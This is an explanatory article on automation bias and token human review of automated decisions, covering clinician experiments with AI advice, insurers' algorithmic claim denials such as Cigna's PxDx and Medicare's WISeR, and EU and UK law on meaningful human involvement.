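The doctors treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

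The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

The second rating was almost exactly right, and the doctors' treatment decisions may explain why the first was not. On average, they treated about 17 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients and left 13 untreated, so they could see how patients did with and without the drug. They left only about three of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered anyway. About 19 patients in that group recovered, compared with 14 in the other, which seemed to confirm the label. But the difference arose only because the doctors had acted on the label and treated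 more of the "highly sensitive" patients.

A hotline or an insurer could make the same mistake if it investigated only the cases that a model flagged. To avoid it, somebody has to check what happens when people act against the AI's advice. In medicine this can be difficult or unethical, since it may mean withholding a treatment that seems to work.

In a second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone, and the doctors failed to realise this too. In the first experiment, neither their general views on AI nor how reliable they thought this AI was significantly predicted how often they gave the drug. The task was very artificial, since a doctor would normally know much more about a patient than the disease's name and a label. But the doctors had no evidence for the labels other than the AI's output.

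### Advice from language models

A language model can give reasons for a wrong diagnosis, and these may persuade doctors more than a score or a coloured mark would. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished.

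Half the doctors saw the recommendations unaltered. For the others, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. Doctors who didn't know which group a participant was in then scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence given and the next steps proposed.

The group given error-free advice scored 84.9% and the group given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors' first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

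These averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the loss among those who consulted it was closer to 40 points.

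The trial shows that doctors with this kind of training can still be misled by wrong AI advice. It had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. Like the mammogram experiment, it compared bad advice with good advice but not with no advice. Doctors given the flawed set of recommendations might still have done better than doctors given none, because three of the six recommendations were sound.

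Doctors can also make too little use of a language model. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors would have done much better if they had copied the model's answers. Overreliance and underuse are hard to remedy together, because a warning that makes doctors more sceptical will also make them reject good advice.

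*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% when they answered questions alone to 82.6% when they used a language model. When a doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor adopted the model's answer 64% of the time. When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor abandoned the right answer about 35% of the time.

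At these rates, the model helps overall unless cases in which only the doctor is right outnumber cases in which only the model is right by more than about 1.8 to 1. Doctors lose about 35 right answers in every 100 cases of the first kind. They gain about as many in 55 cases of the second kind, because they correct 64% of their errors there.

Citations changed the picture a lot. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, doctors adopted 77% of the correct advice, up from 34% without one. But the share of wrong advice that they resisted fell from 92% to 35%. In other words, they followed 8% of the wrong advice without a citation and 65% with one. The citations made doctors more willing to accept advice in general, and worse at telling good advice from bad. (The two sets of questions may also have differed in other ways, such as difficulty.)

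This is a problem for the common idea that a model should cite its sources so that people can check them. A citation helps only if the doctor reads the source, or if the model cites sources less often when it is wrong. Otherwise, a citation makes an answer look reliable even when it is wrong.

### Drafts with errors in them

A doctor who is short of time can send an AI-drafted reply to a patient with a click. Biro and colleagues tested the risk in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025) by giving primary-care doctors AI-drafted replies with planted errors. Some of the doctors sent drafts with the errors still in them. Schlicker and colleagues cite the study as part of the evidence that doctors can't reliably detect and correct AI mistakes.

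Clinicians in live pilots nearly always edited the AI drafts they used, but an edit doesn't show that they found an error. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, researchers commonly measured how much the text changed and how long the message was. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies. A doctor could cut a draft by half and make it sound more natural but leave the wrong dose in it. A better test would count the errors in the drafts and how many of them reached patients.

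### Errors that nobody planted

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, which found the 7% rate of automation bias mentioned earlier, used a working AI system that made its own mistakes. The experts judged 20 images alone, then again two weeks later with the AI's estimate. The system was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The researchers counted a judgement as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for a type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, an expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 turned a right answer into a wrong one. On this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, although the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with its help.

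The 7% is the 38 harmful switches divided by all 560 assessments. Many of those assessments could not have produced a harmful switch, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Among the cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong, the share who switched must have been higher than 7%.

On the other hand, the AI may not have caused all 38 switches. Someone who estimates 27% one day could easily estimate 24% two weeks later without any advice, and the experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI. Both problems affect the 7% figure in opposite directions, so it is a rough guide at best.

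Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. In those cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. This difference could easily be due to chance, because each group had only 19 cases and the estimates varied a lot.

There is better evidence that time pressure made people rely on the AI more. The researchers measured how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The change is fairly small, and a countdown is an odd substitute for time pressure in a hospital, where a doctor has many cases to get through by the evening. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

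Harm can be much rarer when the AI is more accurate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations (0.6%). Only 12 observations (0.2%) met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error, and accuracy improved more often than it fell.

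This result is compatible with the alarming findings from experiments with planted errors. Suppose doctors follow half of all wrong advice. They will be misled on 0.5% of cases if the AI is wrong on 1%, and on 15% if it is wrong on 30%. A low rate of harm may therefore mean only that the AI is rarely wrong, and a hospital could still see more harm if its AI got worse, as the AI did in the heart-sound experiment.

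### Loss of unaided skill

A doctor who uses AI every day may also lose some of the skill needed to notice its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen in real time.

Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards, according to Sánchez.

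That is a worrying drop of about a fifth, but the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign anyone to AI. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Sánchez treats before-and-after comparisons like this one as a reason to investigate further, not as proof. The doctors may also have made less effort on days without their usual help, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

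A Norwegian trial later looked for the same effect and did not find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often each doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

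| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more with AI. Neither group was significantly different after the AI from how it had been before.

In the 2025 study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 27%. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the 95% confidence interval for the change in odds runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A fall as large as the one in the 2025 study therefore looks unlikely in this group, though a smaller one is possible.

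However, the two studies measured different things. The Norwegian trial left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would mostly miss a loss of skill if doctors came to depend on AI to find the smallest growths. These may be where a loss would show. In an earlier randomised trial described by Sánchez, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, and much of the gain came from adenomas of 5 millimetres or less.

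The Norwegian trial is also a before-and-after study, since all the doctors went through the phases in the same order. The inexperienced doctors should have been getting better with practice over those months, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so there is little data on how they coped without the AI.

Beginners might even learn from AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own than doctors who had trained without it. But this retrospective study compared only six doctors, so differences in talent could account for the result.

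A more convincing study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then test both groups unaided. Even if it found that using AI weakened doctors' skills, a hospital might accept the loss. In the randomised trial, AI helped doctors find adenomas in an extra 14% of patients, more than the six-point fall in doctors' unaided detection rate in the 2025 study. The loss would matter most if the AI failed or if doctors had to catch the growths it missed.

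## Health insurers: doctors signing off automated denials

The doctors in those experiments at least looked at an image or read a case before they accepted the AI's advice. At the American insurer Cigna, doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, according to company documents and former employees cited in a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

### From request to denial

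An American health insurer can refuse to pay before or after treatment. Under prior authorisation, the doctor asks the insurer for approval before treating the patient. Otherwise, the doctor sends the insurer a claim afterwards. In both cases, software can check the paperwork before any person sees it.

Software can reject a claim on its own if the paperwork contains a wrong code, as already happens in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. But refusing to pay because a treatment wasn't medically necessary requires a judgement about the patient. Typically, a nurse screens the claim, and the decision is made by a doctor who works for the insurer, called a medical director. A patient who disagrees can appeal to the insurer, and then often to an independent reviewer.

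Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine patient records, check the coverage policy and use their expertise. A doctor who reads the notes may find a good reason why a patient needs a test that most people with the same diagnosis don't, and a signed denial is meant to show that the doctor looked for one.

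KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that insurers denied at least one in eight standard prior authorisation requests in 2025 across three insurance markets. Hughes's *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (2026) reports that individual insurers' rates ranged from 2% to 25%. These rates don't show how many of the denials were wrong, or how many began with an algorithm.

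### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), listed the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for particular illnesses. If a claim paired a diagnosis with a procedure not listed for it, the system marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director to sign. PxDx was a matching rule, much cruder than the AI systems in hospitals, and Cigna had used it for more than a decade.

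In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors signed off on over 300,000 automated claim denials, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One of them, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had handled through PxDx, the automated review system. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said it was incorrect to describe PxDx as letting doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. Cigna added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care.

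The system may well have approved many claims automatically, though ProPublica couldn't establish how many. But those approvals don't explain what doctors did with the claims that failed to match. Former Cigna doctors said the figures on the scorecards were all denials. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, pointed out that the company had been paying such claims before it had the system.

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created the list, gave a better defence, saying that PxDx identified claims Cigna had a right to deny and that refusing unneeded care lowers costs for everyone. If a policy never covers a test for a certain illness, a doctor who reads the file can't change the decision. But Cigna told patients in letters that their care was not medically necessary, which depends on the patient as well as the policy.

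Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one of these letters after a $350 blood test confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found that the test was justified. The second doctor had apparently consulted the records and still made a bad decision, so more time for review wouldn't have prevented every error.

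### What a doctor can read in 1.2 seconds

At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person can read roughly five words in 1.2 seconds, enough for a patient's name and perhaps the name of a test.

The average could include a few careful reviews. If doctors spent 100 seconds on one claim in every hundred and a fifth of a second on each of the others, the average would still be 1.2 seconds, and 99% of the patients would have had no real review. The former employees also said that medical directors saw no patient records.

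At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 75 doctors over the two months. Muney acknowledged that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

Under Baum and Laux's test, Cigna's doctors were in the loop, since the denials needed their signatures. They presumably had the authority to refuse, but they had neither the time nor the information to know when to refuse, so this was a token review. Time per case is a useful check for regulators because it is easy to record and a very short time rules out a proper reading. A long time is much weaker evidence of a proper reading, because a doctor can leave a file open without reading it.

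### Who pays for a wrong denial

Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars. Paying the claim for a cheap test therefore made more sense than reviewing it. PxDx changed this by making denials almost free.

In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It had been paying for every one of these tests without looking at the files. The company estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, and it added the test. If a full review had cost $200, reviewing all of those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, so the change would have saved money only if Cigna skipped full reviews.

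A breast screening programme can weigh the cost of a review against the harm of an error. An insurer that makes the same calculation for itself will leave out most of the harm, because the patient bears it. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, if it wrongly denied 100 claims of $350 and lost every appeal, it would pay five of them and keep $33,250 that it owed. If it paid doctors to find those errors, it would have to pay for both their time and the claims.

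This shows that Cigna had little financial reason to check whether it was denying valid claims, though not that it set out to deny them.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth, another large insurer, is defending a lawsuit over software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a rehabilitation centre. The program, nH Predict, came from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The patients in the lawsuit had Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare.

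The families of two deceased patients brought the case in 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care in violation of the patients' insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that they also allege the tool overrode doctors' decisions.

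An investigation by the health news outlet STAT described how this might have happened. It reported that internal documents showed managers had told clinical staff to aim to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

That would leave almost no room for judgement. If the program projects 20 days, one extra day is a 5% difference. If the goal applied to each patient, staff could not have added even one day to any stay projected at less than 100 days. If it applied to the average, they could have given one patient three more days, but only by taking about three days from others. Either way, an employee who had read the whole file and knew the estimate was wrong might have lacked the authority to act on it.

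UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that runs naviHealth, said the tool helps staff tell families and caregivers what care a patient may need. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes the spokesperson as saying that coverage decisions depend on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

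Both accounts could be partly true. Staff could have applied Medicare's criteria in every case while knowing that their managers were comparing the length of each stay with the estimate. The best evidence would be how often staff departed from the estimate and what happened to those who frequently did.

Some of this evidence may come out in court. In February 2025 a judge allowed part of the case against UnitedHealth to go ahead. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over internal records, including any that show whether it designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The plaintiffs want to represent other patients in a class action, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 14 September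 2026 to submit expert evidence on whether they can.

In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. The plaintiffs say patients overpaid for their insurance. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs object that the company could have raised this defence months earlier. None of these rulings decides whether the allegations are true.

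### What successful appeals can show

Patients who appeal denials are not a random sample, so if an insurer reversed 80% of appealed denials, it would not follow that 80% of all its denials were wrong.

Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims, patients appeal 500 of them, and the insurer reverses 400. If the insurer decided every appeal correctly, we would know that 400 denials were wrong and 100 were right, but we would know nothing about the other 9,500. The true error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 99%.

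To narrow this range, we would need to know who appeals. If patients were equally likely to appeal right and wrong denials, the error rate would be 80%. If they were five times as likely to appeal a wrong denial, it would be 44%, and if 20 times as likely, 17%. People with strong cases probably appeal more often, but some of them may be too ill to do so, or may just pay the bill, as Howrigon said many patients do.

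Appeals also don't always reach the right answer. Van Terheyden lost his first appeal and won his second over the same test. Other patients win because their doctor sends a document that was missing the first time, so the original decision may have been reasonable on the evidence the insurer had.

To estimate the error rate, an insurer could have independent doctors read the full records for a random sample of all denials, including those that nobody appealed. The cost would be modest, and a few hundred of these files would give a far better estimate than thousands of appeals.

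### WISeR: software may approve, but a clinician must deny

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, is due to run until the end of 2031. It started with a short list of services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS excluded emergency care and services that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed.

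Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), a doctor sends a request for approval to the technology company responsible for the state. The company should normally decide within three days. Software can approve the request on its own, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial. After a denial, the doctor can resubmit as often as they like and ask to discuss the case with another clinician. The doctor can also treat the patient without approval, submit a claim and appeal if Medicare refuses to pay.

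A human therefore has to review denials but not approvals. This makes sense if the main aim is to protect patients, since a wrong approval costs Medicare money but a wrong denial can leave someone in pain. It also saves clinicians' time, but it means nobody has to check approvals for waste. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the programme, found that the Ohio company, Innovaccer, had planned to approve every request automatically until its software was ready.

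A clinician could still sign denials without reading the records, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did. CMS says it will audit the companies' decisions, which could reveal whether this happens.

### Paying companies for denials

CMS pays the companies a share of the money their denials save. For each denial that stands, CMS starts with the average payment for that service in the region, subtracts a little for claims that Medicare would have refused anyway, and pays the company a percentage of the rest.

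Suppose a procedure costs $2,000, Medicare would have refused 3% of such claims anyway, and the company's share is 10%. The company earns $194 if it denies the request and nothing if it approves it. If a clinician spends half an hour on a doubtful case and approves it, the company has paid for the clinician's time and lost the $194. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the contractors that normally process Medicare claims are instead reimbursed for the cost of their reviews.

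CMS has tried to counter this incentive. According to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, companies bear the cost of handling resubmissions, receive only one payment however often they deny the same request, and lose that payment if the patient wins an appeal. These rules are sensible, but they work only when somebody contests the denial. Audits don't require that. Their results feed into a quality score that can reduce a company's pay, and CMS can expel a company that makes too many mistakes.

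The quality penalty looks weak. EFF found that low scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. A company that lost the full 10% could make up for it by issuing about 11% more denials that nobody overturned. The threat of expulsion is probably a stronger deterrent, if CMS is willing to use it.

### Early results

Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first, rising to 84% after a physician reviewed the rest. Physician review therefore reversed more than half of the initial refusals.

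The implications for human review depend on who made the initial refusals. If the software did, doctors were correcting it often, which is what the rule is for. But if clinicians had already signed them, as CMS requires for every denial, a second review overturned most of their decisions. Missing paperwork could also explain some of the changes. The final refusal rate of 16% is not far above the one in eight that KFF found among insurers generally, and one would expect more refusals for services chosen because they are often wasteful.

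Other companies may have been stricter. EFF found that two of them denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix, in Washington State, denied more than it approved. Hanson reports that CMS wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions".

The first study of the programme's effects, by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal JAMA, compared the use of these services in WISeR states and elsewhere. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the figures for the first six months:

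| Services | Change in WISeR states | Change in other states |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other services in WISeR | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for WISeR but not introduced | −2% | +5% |

The last row suggests that the programme caused most of the fall, because services that didn't need approval changed much less. The study couldn't show whether patients had needed the care they went without, and it doesn't show that AI made the difference. Medicare introduced prior authorisation for certain other outpatient services, and CMS reports that half-yearly spending on them fell by almost a third, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023.

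The effect faded in the second quarter. Doctors may have learned what to put in their requests, or delays may have pushed procedures from one quarter into the next. In February, CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. Hospitals in Washington State said approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. One company blamed a rushed start, and another said its problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical review. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous".

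In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a proposal to repeal WISeR. The programme still has opponents in both parties, and the temporary law that funds it expires on 11 December 2026.

### What state laws require

State laws that only require a doctor to make the decision leave room for systems like PxDx. A former Cigna official said that some executives thought the system might fall into a "legal gray zone", but that the company's lawyers approved it.

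Some older laws already required more than a signature. California's regulations require a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and Dave Jones, a former insurance commissioner there, doubted that a review lasting seconds would comply. Maryland requires doctors who review claims for certain employer plans to be objective and flexible. The state's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors would struggle to meet this standard if they simply approved the software's output.

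Newer laws deal with software directly. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids AI tools from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or other qualified professional must decide, after considering the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement. Texas went further the same year and barred automated systems from making these denials even in part, which could prevent a doctor from signing a denial that software proposed.

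A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't consider anyone's clinical history, so the California law would clearly prohibit PxDx as ProPublica described it. But a regulator needs records of what doctors opened and for how long to enforce such a law. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through work. Federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, including those in the nH Predict case.

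## Uber drivers and the legal test of real human review

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether Uber staff had really reviewed the dismissal of drivers whom software had flagged for fraud. Uber said its staff had looked into every case. The drivers' rights depended on whether that review was meaningful, because EU data protection law gives people extra protection against significant decisions that a machine makes alone.

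### The risk team in Kraków

Uber told the drivers that it had deactivated their accounts because they had committed fraud. Nobody from the company spoke to them or heard their side, and they lost a significant part of their income, according to a summary of the judgment in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. In a separate case decided in 2021, drivers lost their accounts over irregular trips that Uber's systems associated with fraud, or for allegedly using software to manipulate the driver app. They also got no further explanation and no appeal, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021).

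A flag for an irregular trip has the same weakness as a long call time. An odd route could mean the driver was padding the fare or the police had closed a bridge. Someone who sees only the trip data may not be able to tell which, but the driver usually can.

Uber said that at least one member of its risk team in Kraków, Poland, had investigated each case by hand after the software flagged it. The lower court accepted that people were involved, but the appeal court overturned this, finding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), where a barrister who assisted the drivers works. The appeal court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, then used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

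The court found that Uber had failed to show that the team did much more than approve flags unread. It did not establish that the team approved every flag that way. This seems fair, because only Uber could have known what share of flags the team rejected, what its members looked at and how long they took. If the team had rejected a third of the flags, it would have been hard to call its work symbolic.

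The court ordered Uber to disclose to the drivers the factors behind the decisions and their relative weights at an aggregate level, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* by the drivers' union ADCU. The court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information needed to explain the decisions, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* notes. According to WageIndicator, the court held in a companion ruling the same day that the information must be complete enough for a driver to understand or challenge a decision, and that a PDF did not count as machine-readable data.

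Six months later, a lower court found that Uber had not complied in the cases of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. It ordered the company to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day (Faragher, 2023, *Uber fined after ‘robo-firing’ drivers*).

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The drivers relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree, as losing their livelihood clearly does.

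A company can automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A separate article entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved.

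Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to put a person in the loop. If a reviewer has a real say, the company avoids both the article's restriction and its safeguards. A driver wrongly dismissed by a reviewer who spent ten minutes on the file therefore has no right under Article 22 to demand that a person look at the case, although a driver dismissed by software alone does.

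The Uber judgment stops companies from getting this benefit with a token review, but it doesn't help people whose reviewer took the job seriously and still relied too much on the software.

Courts had applied the article to platform work before. Anton Ekker, the lawyer for the drivers in a 2021 case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, said that to his knowledge it was the first time a court had found workers to be subject to automated decisions in this sense (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021).

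### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled on a different arrangement, in which one company produces a score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in broad terms and argued that the bank had made the decision.

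The Court of Justice held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The judges worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to explain.

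The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having another company's employee sign off on a score, because the test is how much the score influences the result. The court didn't say how strong that influence has to be. A lender that refuses 99% of people with poor scores is an easy case, but it's harder to say whether Article 22 applies to one that refuses 70% of them after reading their bank statements.

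In 2025, the same court ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a comprehensible account of the procedure and principles applied to her data, but not necessarily to the algorithm. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

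### What a reviewer needs

EU data protection authorities had already warned in guidelines from 2018 that companies can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Together with newer rules elsewhere, their guidance gives a fairly consistent list of what a reviewer needs:

- **Authority.** The reviewer must be able to change the result. A job title isn't enough if managers punish people for departing from the software.
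- **Competence.** The reviewer must understand the kind of decision and know how to interpret the output, including what the system is bad at.
- **Information beyond the score.** The EU guidelines expect reviewers to consider all the relevant data. Someone who sees only a flag can repeat it but can't check it.
- **Time.** The EU guidelines don't set a minimum, but a reviewer can't consider all the relevant data in a second or two.

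California's privacy regulations turn much of this into a formal test. From January 2027, they cover tools that make significant decisions without "human involvement". According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. As in Europe, the rules don't apply to a company that passes the test.

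Cigna's doctors were qualified but would have failed the conditions on time and information. Uber couldn't show what its team had done. A company can meet all four conditions on paper without evidence that its reviewers use them.

### The United Kingdom

Several of the Uber drivers worked in Britain, where the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced the UK's version of Article 22. The new rules took effect in February 2026.

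Companies in the UK can automate significant decisions much more freely than before. The old restriction now applies mainly to sensitive data, such as health records. For other data, a company must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which puts the idea behind the Uber judgment into statute. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Under the data protection regulator's guidance on AI, reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation instead of applying it routinely, and take account of factors the system left out.

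Uber could now openly use software to dismiss a British driver and offer a review afterwards, so it would have less need to pretend that a person had made the decision. That might be more honest, but the driver could be out of work until someone carried out the review.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to the design of "high-risk" AI systems, rather than to decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. High-risk systems include many of those used to hire and evaluate workers, assess people's credit or decide who gets public benefits. Software that scores call-centre agents could count as high-risk.

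Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term the Act uses. Under another article, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

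Article 14 names a psychological bias, which is unusual for a law and should make it harder for a developer to claim that "accept" and "override" buttons are enough. But awareness of the bias is a weak remedy, as Skitka's students and the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan showed. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a developer could probably comply by adding a warning and some training material without testing whether either works.

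The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Their opinions may still not be independent, since the same high-confidence match could sway both of them.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, Article 14 doesn't yet bind anyone, so people who want to challenge a token review have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

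### The Platform Work Directive

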